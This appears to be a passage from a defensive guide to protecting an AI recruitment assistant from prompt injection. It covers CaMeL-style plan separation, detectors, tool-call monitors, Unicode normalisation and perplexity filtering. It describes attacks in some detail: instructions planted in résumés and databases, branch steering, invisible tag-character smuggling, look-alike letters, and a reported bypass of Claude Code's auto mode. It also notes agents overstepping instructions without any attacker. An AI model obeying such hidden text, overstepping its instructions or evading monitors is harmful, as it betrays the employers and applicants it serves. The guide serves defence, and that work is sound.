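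### How CaMeL separates control from data

CaMeL, published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is a full code-then-execute system. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it fixes a flaw in his own dual LLM pattern. In that pattern, if a recruiter asks the assistant to send an interview invitation to the address in a candidate's résumé, the quarantined model has to find the address. A planted instruction could make it return the attacker's address instead, and the plan would run as intended but send the invitation to the attacker.

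CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the recruiter's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python: fetch the résumé, extract the address, send the invitation.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter passes the résumé to the quarantined model, which must return a value in the form of an email address.
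4. The interpreter stores the value with labels, called capabilities, that record where it came from and who may read it. It also tracks every later value that derives from this one.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call. The employer's policy might allow email only to the address on the application form, and otherwise ask the recruiter.

The first step fixes which tools run and in what order (the control flow). The labels and policies govern what goes into each call (the data flow). The privileged model refers to the address only by its variable name, so no text in the résumé can change the plan.

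A conventional sandbox, which confines a program to certain resources, lacks this second check. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a sandbox that permits email also permits a plausible email full of stolen data. Willison adds that the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the employer's own computers, which helps privacy because the company that supplies the privileged model then never sees a résumé.

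The main drawback is that the application becomes less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks with planted instructions. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. CaMeL might do better if its makers ran the test, because the rerun used an adapted version of its published code and the researchers had an interest in the result. Even so, an employer should test such a system on its own tasks before buying it. CaMeL's makers also acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain the policies. Policies that ask for approval too often bring back the problem of the tired recruiter.

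### Improvements and criticisms since 2025

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it starts. It maps every path the program could take and tests the paths against rules about order, for example that no rejection goes out before a recruiter has approved it. If a path breaks a rule, the system shows that path to the privileged model, which rewrites the plan. This avoids running a plan that would fail near the end. Because the method simplifies loops, it sometimes blocks a safe plan. CaMeL still checks any rule that depends on values known only at run time.

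Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, found that its protection can fail when several agents work together. They built a system in which one agent took the user's request, a second searched a database of job applicants and a third sent messages. Each agent ran CaMeL separately, without any policies. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. An instruction planted in the database made the third agent also email the applicants' details to an outsider.

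The first two agents had treated the database text as untrusted. But the first agent then included its summary in a request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Policies might have limited the damage, but not if they relied on labels that were lost when the text passed between agents. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have been safer.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On a multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The added protection made the agents less useful, but only modestly with the strongest of the five models tested. This suggests the poor completion rate in the SecureClaw test may improve as models get better at writing plans.

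Some conflicts between security and usefulness will remain even with better models. If a recruiter tells the assistant to do whatever a hiring manager's email asks, the assistant's plan has to depend on text it has not yet read. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a comparable agent built on a formally verified interpreter, and reports that some classes of task are possible only if the defences are relaxed. Its design makes the developer declare each exception openly, whereas the comparison with CaMeL exposed gaps in CaMeL's defences.

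*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies a weakness in any plan that contains a choice. For example, a recruitment plan might invite candidates who hold a licence and reject the others. An attacker who controls what the assistant sees can make it take the wrong branch without adding a step to the plan. The paper calls this attack branch steering. Policies are also harder to write for agents that operate a screen, because a tool such as "click" has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

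### What these measures cannot stop

An attack can make the assistant give a false answer without calling a tool. If a recruiter asks for a candidate's weaknesses, a planted instruction can make the model reply that there are none without using any privilege or departing from its plan. In the map-reduce design, the isolated model might report twelve years of experience where the visible résumé shows two. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this tolerable because an applicant could get the same result by sending an especially good-looking résumé. This underestimates the harm, since a recruiter can't question a claim hidden from view, and an applicant who rises in a ranking pushes others down. The assistant can reduce the risk by showing the passage that supports each value, so that the recruiter can notice if it is missing from the visible page.

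Most of these designs also trust the user. If a recruiter types a hostile request, or unknowingly pastes one from a web page, the system treats it as instructions for the plan rather than as data. Only the recruiter's own access rights then limit the harm, which is why instructions from recruiters are restricted to those rights in the first table.

Most of what Zhang and colleagues found was hidden keywords, which contain no instruction to block. An isolated model with no tools would copy them into the skills field just as it copies visible ones. To catch them, the employer has to compare the text the software extracts with what a person sees on the page.

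## Detecting injected instructions

Restricting the recruitment assistant's tools limits what a planted instruction can do, but it doesn't alert the employer to the instruction, as a detector can. Some detectors scan incoming text, some examine signals inside the model, and others check the tool calls that the model proposes. All of them miss some attacks and raise some false alarms. Their error rates vary so much between tests that a rate measured on someone else's documents is a poor guide to the rate on an employer's own.

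### Pattern rules

With pattern rules, ordinary software searches text for phrases or structures known from earlier attacks, such as a command to disregard previous instructions. The rules are therefore fast and inexpensive to run, and an employer can easily explain to an applicant why one flagged a résumé. The matching does not depend on what the recruiter asked for.

The open-source detector prompt-shield combines such rules with other methods. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, its developer, Munirathinam (2026), ran the rules alone on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks, and they caught 63%. They caught about 92% of explicit overrides, which tell the model to drop its instructions, and about 99% of attempts to extract data, which often contain telltale strings such as web addresses.

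The rules reached only about 35 to 45% on subtle indirect injections, which read like ordinary requests. Results for individual attack sets varied more widely, from 12% to 75%, with an average of about 37%. An employer who relied on such rules would probably catch a crude command in a résumé but miss one worded like a normal note to the recruiter.

The false-alarm rate also depended on the text. The rules flagged about 1% of one set of harmless prompts that contained attack-like words, but 32% of another, in which legitimate administrative requests resembled attacks.

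### Fine-tuned classifiers

A fine-tuned classifier is a small language model that developers have trained further on examples labelled as attacks or as harmless. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the application treats any text that scores above a chosen threshold as an attack. Unlike a rule, a classifier can detect an attack with new wording, if the wording resembles its training examples.

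Most classifiers read only the text, without the user's request. They also have a length limit. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested models with limits between 512 and 2,048 tokens. Some split a longer document into pieces, but others ignore everything past the limit, so an employer should check that a detector reads the whole résumé.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how often detectors missed attacks and how often they blocked harmless text. They trained three detectors on about 27,000 prompts and compared them with four existing ones and a simple set of keyword rules. The main test had 3,918 prompts, about half of them attacks. A second set had 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security or resemble instructions, so any flag was a false alarm.

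| Detector | Attacks missed in the main test | Difficult harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 97% | 23% |
| ProtectAI | 14% | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 6% | 80% |
| Prompt Guard 2, from Meta | 63% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3, a general safety filter | 58% | 18% |
| Best detector trained on the benchmark | Under 2% | 38% |

The second set is deliberately hard, so these false-positive rates don't represent everyday text. But some real documents are also hard to classify. An engineer who has worked on AI security may well mention system prompts and injection attacks in a résumé, and a detector could flag the résumé because it describes that relevant experience. Google had the same difficulty in its April 2026 scan of the web, where early experiments mostly turned up research papers, educational posts and security articles about prompt injection.

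Shire and Kim looked for a threshold that would flag at most 10% of the difficult harmless prompts taken from public collections and still score at least 0.95 on F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are real. No threshold achieved both for any detector they had trained. The lowest false-positive rate averaged 23%, because the best detector gave many of the harmless prompts scores above 0.9, as high as those of real attacks.

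Shire and Kim added 419 difficult harmless examples to the training data. The best detector's false-positive rate then fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar prompts that they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. A vendor that tests a detector on examples it wrote could therefore honestly report that it has fixed false alarms, even though its customers would still get them.

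### Why a good test score may not carry over

Liu tested 15 detectors on the records and confirmations that tools return, which make up most of what agents read. To ensure the text was harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two simulated agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker present. At their default thresholds, the detectors wrongly flagged between 0% and more than 90% of these outputs. PIGuard, for example, classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with complete confidence.

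False alarms add up over a task, because a single one can stop it. ProtectAI's second version flagged 30% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, which would have blocked 69% of the tasks. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, an assistant that reads ten résumés for one request would be interrupted nearly 10% of the time, if the errors were independent.

Liu then set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless items in each test. PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. A detector from Horizon-Labs caught the most attacks on both agent benchmarks, 82% on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench, but only 38% on BIPIA. Liu found no attacks from either agent benchmark in the detector's training sources that could be checked, but those sources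 included tool results with planted instructions.

The kind of document in the training data therefore seems to matter more than the particular attacks. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs containing those 53 instructions and 56% of the outputs containing the nine that were not in its training data. *CAITLYN* (2026), a study of automated defences, reports a similar drop for another classifier, from 96% on attacks from AgentDojo to 15% on a different test set.

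False-positive rates carried over better between the two agent benchmarks. Detectors that flagged too much on one usually did so on the other, but their behaviour on ordinary prose did not predict this. An employer choosing a classifier should prefer one trained on résumés or similar documents, and should measure its false-positive rate on the employer's own files.

### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the defender gives a separate model an instruction with a predictable result, such as repeating a random code, followed by the suspect document. If the model repeats the code, the document has probably not diverted it; otherwise, the document may contain a competing instruction. DataSentinel uses a model trained for this test against simulated attacks that adapt to the model.

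The test misses injections that don't stop the model from following the planted instruction, and it wrongly flags harmless text that distracts the model from it. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, tested DataSentinel on simulated agents in eight subject areas. When the instructions were in tool results, it missed between 0% and 31% of attacks, depending on the area, and wrongly flagged between 0% and 48% of harmless results. When users typed the instructions, it missed 31% to 73% of attacks. Zhang and colleagues found a false-positive rate above 90% on real résumés, so DataSentinel would be unusable there without substantial changes.

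### A second model as judge

A judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the text, and often the user's request, and classifies the text as an attack or not. Developers can change what it looks for by editing its prompt, without retraining it. Liu tested two fairly small models as judges. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks. The best classifiers did better at a much lower cost per document.

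The attacks a judge detects depend on the question in its prompt. Liu asked whether the text tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. One judge given this question detected more than 60% of BIPIA's code attacks but only 1% of injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. An injection in a résumé meant to improve the applicant's ranking is an attack of the second kind, so a recruitment judge should be asked explicitly about attempts to influence an assessment. Liu did not test how many extra false alarms a broader question would cause.

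A judge is also a language model reading hostile text, so an attacker can try to inject it too. A model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that, of the injections models followed, the same models had flagged 74% in a separate test. Ordinary software should therefore enforce the judge's verdict, instead of leaving the assistant to act on it.

### Reading the model's internal signals

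Some detectors use the numbers a model computes internally while it processes the text. They therefore suit a company that runs an open model on its own computers, but a company that reaches a model only through a supplier's interface normally can't use them.

AlignSentinel measures attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. Each layer of the model computes these weights in many parallel units called heads. When the recruitment assistant reads a résumé, AlignSentinel would record how strongly each token of the résumé attends to each token of the recruiter's request. A small classifier then combines these measurements. Planted instructions that conflict with the request usually attend to it more weakly than harmless text does.

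The classifier sorts text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that fit that task, and text with no relevant instructions. Most detectors recognise only two classes and may treat any instruction as an attack. Job applicants often write harmless instructions, such as a request not to contact their current employer, so the extra class could prevent many false alarms.

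Jia and colleagues trained AlignSentinel on eight simulated agents in each subject area and tested it on two others. The better of its two versions missed at most 1% of attacks and flagged at most 1% of harmless inputs in any area. On IHEval, a benchmark from another team, it still caught the planted instructions in tool results but missed 4% to 10% of conflicting instructions in user prompts, depending on the underlying model.

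These are the best results of any detector here, but GPT-4o wrote both the training and test examples for the main experiment, and Liu's findings suggest that such scores may fall on real documents. Prompt Guard 2's results also depend heavily on the choice of test. In the main experiment, it caught at most 30% of the planted instructions in any subject area, whereas in Liu's tests a version of the same size caught 69% on AgentDojo and 58% on τ-bench. Different thresholds may explain part of the gap.

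### Presence or success

An injection can be present without having any effect, and detectors differ in whether they pick up its presence or its effect. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five ways of reading internal signals in two open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They gave each model 2,000 injected prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. Qwen followed the injection in 800 cases and Gemma in 569.

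Each method's score is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the two methods with the clearest contrast.

| Method | Model | Successful attacks | Unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Qwen | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker | Gemma | 0.887 | 0.636 |
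| PIShield | Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield | Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker measures whether the model's attention has shifted away from the trusted instruction, which is close to measuring whether the attack is working. PIShield was trained to tell injected prompts from clean ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that it gives high scores to attacks that fail because a blatant injection is easy for the model to notice and therefore to refuse. Of the other three methods, two gave higher scores to successful attacks and one to unsuccessful attacks, on both models.

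The evidence is preliminary. Both models are fairly small, all the prompts had the same format, and Gupta and Tembey had to adapt the methods for a common test. They also replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions, so the success rates do not describe ordinary traffic. However, they cite a similar result from another study, BASIS, in which a detector separated injected from clean prompts perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but was much worse at predicting which attacks would succeed (0.707).

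An employer has reason to want both signals. Detecting that an injection has succeeded is the better trigger for stopping the assistant before it acts. The employer can also identify applicants who tried and failed if the system detects the presence of an injection, and CEN-CENELEC's draft standard counts identifying an attempted attack as detection. If a supplier quotes a single accuracy figure, the employer should ask which of the two it measured.

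### Comparing tool calls with the request

A tool-call monitor checks what the assistant is about to do. If a recruiter asks for a summary of one résumé and the assistant tries to search for other candidates' salaries, the monitor can stop the search without identifying the cause, so the wording of the injection matters much less.

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a monitor of this kind. A language model compares each proposed call with the user's goal and returns a confidence score, and the software stops the call if the score reaches a threshold. The monitor also checks the data that the call returns. In one example, a user asks about the weather, and the assistant also tries to wire money.

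OpenAI tested the monitor on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a misaligned action. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, the monitor caught 98.6% of these actions at a 1% false-positive rate. With the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, it caught none at that rate, so an employer should not switch to a cheaper model without retesting the monitor. The published examples are blatant, such as looking up bank accounts when the user wanted to schedule a meeting. If an injected instruction triggered a search of the candidate database, the search would be harder to distinguish from a recruiter's normal work.

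Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers of defense in its coding agent. The first scans files, web pages and other tool results, and adds a warning to the context if it finds a likely injection. The second is a model that judges each risky action before it runs. It receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own explanations. An instruction planted in a file therefore can't reach this model directly, and a hijacked agent can't use its explanations to persuade the model to allow an action.

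The judge works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs on the side of blocking, and the second applies slower reasoning only to the actions the first flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some dangerous actions that the first had flagged, which raised the miss rate on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data from 1.8% to 5.7%. The full system also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions with no attacker involved. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

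Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the judge. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the judge more information about the environment it was protecting. Anthropic reports that in July 2026 tests by Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against its three latest models with auto mode on, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable safeguard. But Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that in August the researcher Rehberger got an attack from outside that test set past auto mode in three of five runs, using steps that each looked reasonable.

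Google uses a similar separation in its Chrome browser. According to Google Cloud, an isolated model called the "user alignment critic" reads only metadata about the agent's proposed actions and can veto them.

When the assistant tries to email an address the recruiter never mentioned, a monitor that can't see tool results can't tell whether the address came from the candidate's application or from a planted instruction. Monitors also miss attacks that need no suspicious tool call. If the recruiter asks the assistant to invite the three best candidates and an injection changes which three it picks, the invitations still match the request.

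### What the error rates mean for 50,000 documents

Suppose again that 50 of the recruitment assistant's 50,000 monthly documents contain injected instructions. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 47 of them and flag about 500 harmless documents, so about one alert in 12 would be real.

The share of alerts that are real is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-positive rate and *p* is the share of documents that contain an attack. Because *p* is small here, the result depends mostly on the false-positive rate.

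| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 47 | 500 | 1 in 12 | 3 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 47 | 50 | About half | 3 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 30 | 50 | 3 in 8 | 20 |

If each alert takes five minutes to review, the first detector creates about 46 hours of work a month and the second about 8. If the lower false-positive rate comes from a higher threshold, the detection rate can fall too, as in the third row, where it is a hypothetical 60%. An employer needs to know the detection rate at the threshold it will use.

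Shire and Kim did the same calculation with the error rates they had measured. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, only 7% of their best detector's alerts would be real. That detector had an F1 score of 0.988 in a test where about half the prompts were attacks.

### Where to place detectors, and what they cost

The delay figures below for rules and classifiers come from *CAITLYN*, and those for tool-call monitors come from OpenAI's tests of models released in 2025. Newer models may be faster.

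| Kind | What it reads | Delay per check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | The text | 0.01 seconds | Keeping the rules up to date |
| Fine-tuned classifier | The text | 0.05 to 0.07 seconds | Modest computing power |
| Known-answer test | The text after a planted instruction | One short model call | A model call for every document |
| Judge | The text, often with the user's request | One model call | A fee for every token, if a supplier runs it |
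| Internal signals | Activity inside the model | Little, if the application already runs that model | Running an open model |
| Tool-call monitor | The request and the proposed call | 1.2 to 5.9 seconds (medians) | A model call for every risky action |

A classifier that takes 0.06 seconds per document would need about 50 minutes of computing time for the month's 50,000 documents. A judge that takes 1.5 seconds per document would need about 21 hours, or about 14 minutes if it read only the classifier's 547 alerts. Using the judge only on alerts saves money and removes some false alarms, but the judge can't catch an attack that the classifier missed.

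Running different detectors side by side can recover some of those attacks. One of prompt-shield's other methods looks for abrupt changes in writing style. It scored perfectly on documents that Munirathinam had built with the method in mind, then caught none of the 30 injections in a new set of business documents. The rules, this method and a third one together caught 22 of the 30, and the published scores imply two false alarms among the 20 clean documents. But each detector that can flag an input on its own adds its false positives to the total.

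For the recruitment assistant, the first check should run at intake, after the software has extracted the text and before the résumé enters the database. Each résumé then needs one scan instead of one per search. The employer should rescan stored résumés when it updates the detector, since the earlier version may have missed an instruction. Emails and web pages need a check each time the assistant fetches them, and a tool-call monitor should run immediately before any action with consequences.

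The checks do not always have to delay the work. According to The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025), Chrome's injection classifier runs in parallel with the model that plans the agent's actions. The recruitment assistant could likewise start reading a document during the scan, as long as the software blocks all tool calls until the scan is complete and its result is available.

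The format of the text can also cause false positives. When Liu removed the field labels that AgentDojo adds to tool results, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20% to 7% and its detection rate barely changed. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, PIGuard still detected only 3% of injections, so cleaner input can't make up for a detector that is unsuited to the material.

### Setting the threshold

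An employer can set the threshold by scoring a sample of its own harmless documents and choosing a value at which the detector flags only an acceptable share of them. It should then measure what share of documents with known injections the detector catches at that threshold. A supplier's default is a poor substitute. When Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times, changing only the random starting point, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A new version of a detector therefore needs a new threshold.

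The sample has to be large enough to test the target false-positive rate. *PVDetector* (2026), a study of another internal-signal detector, set its thresholds on 100 harmless queries to keep false positives at or below 1%. But one false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, which would mean 2,500 false alarms a month for the recruitment assistant. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, an employer would need about 3,000 harmless résumés with no false alarms. People should check the sample first, since some résumés presumed harmless may contain real injections.

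The sample should also include the languages, occupations and file formats represented in the applications the employer receives. A low average can hide a high rate for one group, such as security engineers or applicants who write in a second language.

### Whether to block, strip or flag

The right response to a flag depends on how much harm a false alarm does. In the first row of the base-rate table, rejecting every flagged résumé would turn away about 500 innocent applicants a month to stop 47 attacks. Blocking a tool call does far less harm, because the assistant can try something else. Anthropic's agent receives the reason for each blocked call and looks for a safer route. The software hands over to a person after three blocked calls in a row or 20 in a session.

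Stripping removes the suspect passage and lets the rest of the document through. It works well for text that human readers can't see, because an honest applicant loses little. It is riskier for visible text, where the detector may delete a real qualification. Removing one passage also doesn't guarantee that the rest is safe. Flagging keeps the document intact, but it doesn't prevent harm if the assistant continues with access to all its tools before anyone reads the alert.

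For the recruitment assistant, these responses would be reasonable:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Invisible text in a résumé | Strip it from the model's copy, keep the original and flag it |
| Suspected instruction in visible text | Keep the résumé away from any model with tools until a recruiter has reviewed it |
| Tool call that does not match the request | Block it and let the assistant try again |
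| Repeated blocked calls in one session | Stop the session and alert security staff |

A flag should not lower an applicant's score. The recruiter should see the flagged passage beside the original page and decide whether it is an attack, text left over from a template, or an ordinary sentence that the detector flagged by mistake.

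## Handling perturbed inputs

The model and the detector process text as tokens, and two passages that look the same to a recruiter can produce different tokens. If one letter of "Python" on a résumé is Cyrillic, the word looks normal, but a keyword search misses it and the model receives unusual word fragments. Perturbed inputs like this one, which the AI Act calls "adversarial examples", can mislead the model or hide an injection from a detector. Honest applicants also produce odd characters, for instance by copying text out of a PDF, so a defence can't treat every odd character as an attack.

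### The kinds of alteration

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes many characters with no visible shape of their own, such as those that join letters or select a variant of the preceding character. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and 130 remained invisible. *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026), by the security vendor FireTail, reports that a single emoji can carry hidden text. Look-alike characters are visible but come from another alphabet.

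Misspelling and encoding visibly change the text, for example by replacing letters with digits. Shire and Kim included such text in PIDS-Bench, along with look-alike and invisible characters.

An optimised string is a sequence of characters that an attacker's software finds by trying many variations until the model errs. According to OWASP, the search typically takes thousands of queries if the attacker knows nothing about the model, and about a tenth as many if the attacker knows everything about it. An attacker who prepares the string on a similar model doesn't need to query the target during the search, so a query limit does not prevent that method.

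Altered images are a risk for any application that accepts pictures or scans. Scaling an image can give the model a different picture from the one the user saw. The security company Trail of Bits exploited this in several production systems, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant.

### Normalising characters

The first defence is to convert the text to a standard form before anything else processes it. NFKC, one of several forms defined by Unicode, turns full-width letters, decorative letters and joined letters such as "ﬁ" into ordinary ones. It can also change the meaning, for example by turning "10⁵ users" into "105 users", so the employer should keep the original and show it to the recruiter.

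NFKC does not change the Cyrillic letter in "Python", because it is a real letter of another alphabet. Software needs Unicode's table of look-alikes to find it. Converting every look-alike would garble a name written in Russian, so flagging single words that mix alphabets is safer. The Unicode Consortium (2026) announced significant revisions to the table for version 18.0, and a filter built on an older version will not include them.

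Next, the software removes invisible characters. Graves (2026) points out in *Reverse CAPTCHA* that removing all of them would damage some text, because some Indic scripts and many emoji need an invisible joiner to display correctly. An applicant's name, for example, could come out misspelled.

*Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026), a proposal to the Unicode Consortium, suggests a more precise rule. It defines when an invisible character is "misplaced", such as when a variation selector has no suitable character before it or when two identical joiners appear in a row. It recommends that software display a misplaced character as a missing-character symbol, so that readers notice it. The recruitment assistant could use the same definition to decide what to remove from the model's copy, and leave correctly placed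 joiners alone.

Tag characters are an invisible copy of the basic Latin alphabet, digits and punctuation, and their main legitimate use is in the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* recommends removing all of them, even though those flags will then appear as plain black ones. AWS also warns that in Java, removing some characters can join the remaining fragments into a new tag character, so the filter has to repeat until the text stops changing.

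The detector should run after normalisation, on the text that the model will receive. Normalisation does not help against white text on a white page, because the characters are ordinary, so the employer still has to compare the extracted text with the visible page.

Images need a similar step. The application can convert every image to one size and format, and show the recruiter the version that the model receives. The recruitment assistant could also discard applicants' photographs, which it doesn't need.

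### Who should remove invisible characters

AI companies disagree about whether a model that follows instructions in invisible text has a security flaw. OpenAI filters invisible tag characters before they reach its models. Rehberger, who found several of these problems, wrote in Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* that he knew of no other vendor that did. To his knowledge, Anthropic did not intend to change its models, which leaves the filtering to companies that build on Claude.

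Amazon was one of those companies. Its coding assistant followed invisible instructions until August 2025, when AWS fixed the problem about a month after Rehberger reported it. AWS issued no public advisory. It now calls such protections "fundamental components for critical generative AI applications rather than optional additions". Microsoft had fixed a similar problem in Copilot by August 2024, according to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024).

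Google has taken both positions. It accepted a report about Gemini as a valid bug in February 2024, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, but Rehberger found that the problem was still there in August 2025. When FireTail reported a similar weakness, Google replied that it was not a security bug because it "can only result in social engineering" (quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*). Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) interpreted this as Google holding the user responsible.

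Google's argument that this is social engineering is weak where the model can act. Social engineering means tricking a person, but in Rehberger's test of Jules, Google's coding agent, text invisible to the user made the agent write and run code that the user had not asked for. A better argument for leaving the filter to applications is that a model vendor doesn't know which characters a customer needs. But then every developer has to build the same filter, and some will forget.

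FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted hidden text, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. A buyer can't tell from testing a chatbot whether the underlying model resists hidden text, because the chatbot may have filters that are missing when a developer connects to the model directly.

Graves did connect directly, and tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models that newer ones have since replaced. The models obeyed hidden text in at most 1.1% of trials when they had no tool for running code and no hint that the text was there. With the tool but no hint, they obeyed in up to 11%. When the system prompt also explained how to decode the text, the most susceptible models obeyed in 98% to 100%. An applicant normally can't write to the system prompt, so the lower figures are the better guide for résumés. The increase when models had the tool is also a reason not to give the recruitment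 assistant a code tool it doesn't need.

In the same tests, GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions hidden in tag characters, as one would expect if OpenAI filters those characters. But it followed instructions in a different invisible encoding in about 70% of trials when it had both the tool and a hint. The recruitment assistant should therefore have its own filter, whichever model it uses.

### Flagging unlikely text

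Optimised strings often look like gibberish, and a language model can measure how improbable a text is. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens) )

*N* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability that the scoring model assigned to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The application flags any text whose perplexity is above a threshold.

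A short string hardly changes the perplexity of a long document. For example, a résumé might contain 980 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1 in 20 each, and a 20-token string whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 5,000. The perplexity of the whole résumé is only about 22. If the software scores the résumé in windows of 20 tokens, the string stands out at 5,000, but each of the 50 windows can cause a false alarm. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per window and independent errors, about 5% of harmless résumés would be flagged at least once, or roughly 2,500 of the recruitment assistant's 50,000 monthly documents.

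High perplexity shows only that the scoring model predicted the text poorly. Program code, part numbers, chemical names and languages that were rare in the model's training data can all score high. A single threshold could therefore flag a chemist's résumé, or most résumés written in Amharic. Separate thresholds for each language and document type would help, but an employer may have too few harmless résumés in a rare language to set a threshold for it.

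Perplexity filtering also misses attacks in fluent prose, because an instruction in ordinary English has ordinary perplexity. Researchers proposed these filters in 2023, when gibberish strings were the main concern. According to Shire and Kim, an evaluation by Jain and colleagues from that period found that neither perplexity filtering nor paraphrasing the input gave robust protection across types of attack. OWASP reaches a similar conclusion about anomaly detection in general, since attackers design perturbed inputs to resemble normal ones. An employer can still use high perplexity as an extra reason to look at a document, since it is inexpensive to measure.

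### Voting over altered copies

Many optimised strings stop working if a few characters change. A defender can use this by making several copies of a document, altering each one at random, asking the model the same question about every copy and taking the majority answer.

Suppose that the model resists an attack on any one copy with probability 0.8, and that the 11 copies are independent. The majority resists if at least six copies do:

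Σ (from *k* = 6 to 11) C(11, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(11 − *k*) ≈ 0.988

C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of 11. Voting would reduce the attacker's chance of success from 20% to about 1%.

In practice the copies are not independent, because they all come from one document and the same model reads them. Random typing errors may break an optimised string, but a plainly worded instruction survives them in every copy. If 80% of attacks fail on all copies and 20% succeed on all of them, each copy resists with an average probability of 0.8. The majority does too, so the ten extra copies add no protection. In a milder case, the model resists half of the attacks with probability 0.95 per copy and the other half with probability 0.65. The average is again 0.8, but the majority resists only about 93% of the time.

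Recent tests on images support this caution. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues of diffusion purification, a defence that adds random noise to an image, then cleans it with a generative model. Earlier tests overstated the defence's strength, partly because they sampled too few random versions. When tested correctly, its robustness collapsed, even with a majority vote. The study did not cover text, so it provides no failure rate for résumés.

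Voting also takes 11 model calls per document, or 550,000 a month for the recruitment assistant. It works only for answers that software can count, such as whether an applicant holds a licence, and not for draft emails. OWASP describes a variant with fewer calls, in which the model answers once from the original and once from each of one or more distorted copies. If the answers differ strongly, the application raises an alert and can use the answer from a distorted copy. Otherwise it uses the answer from the original, so distortion doesn't reduce accuracy for most harmless documents.

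### What a certificate guarantees

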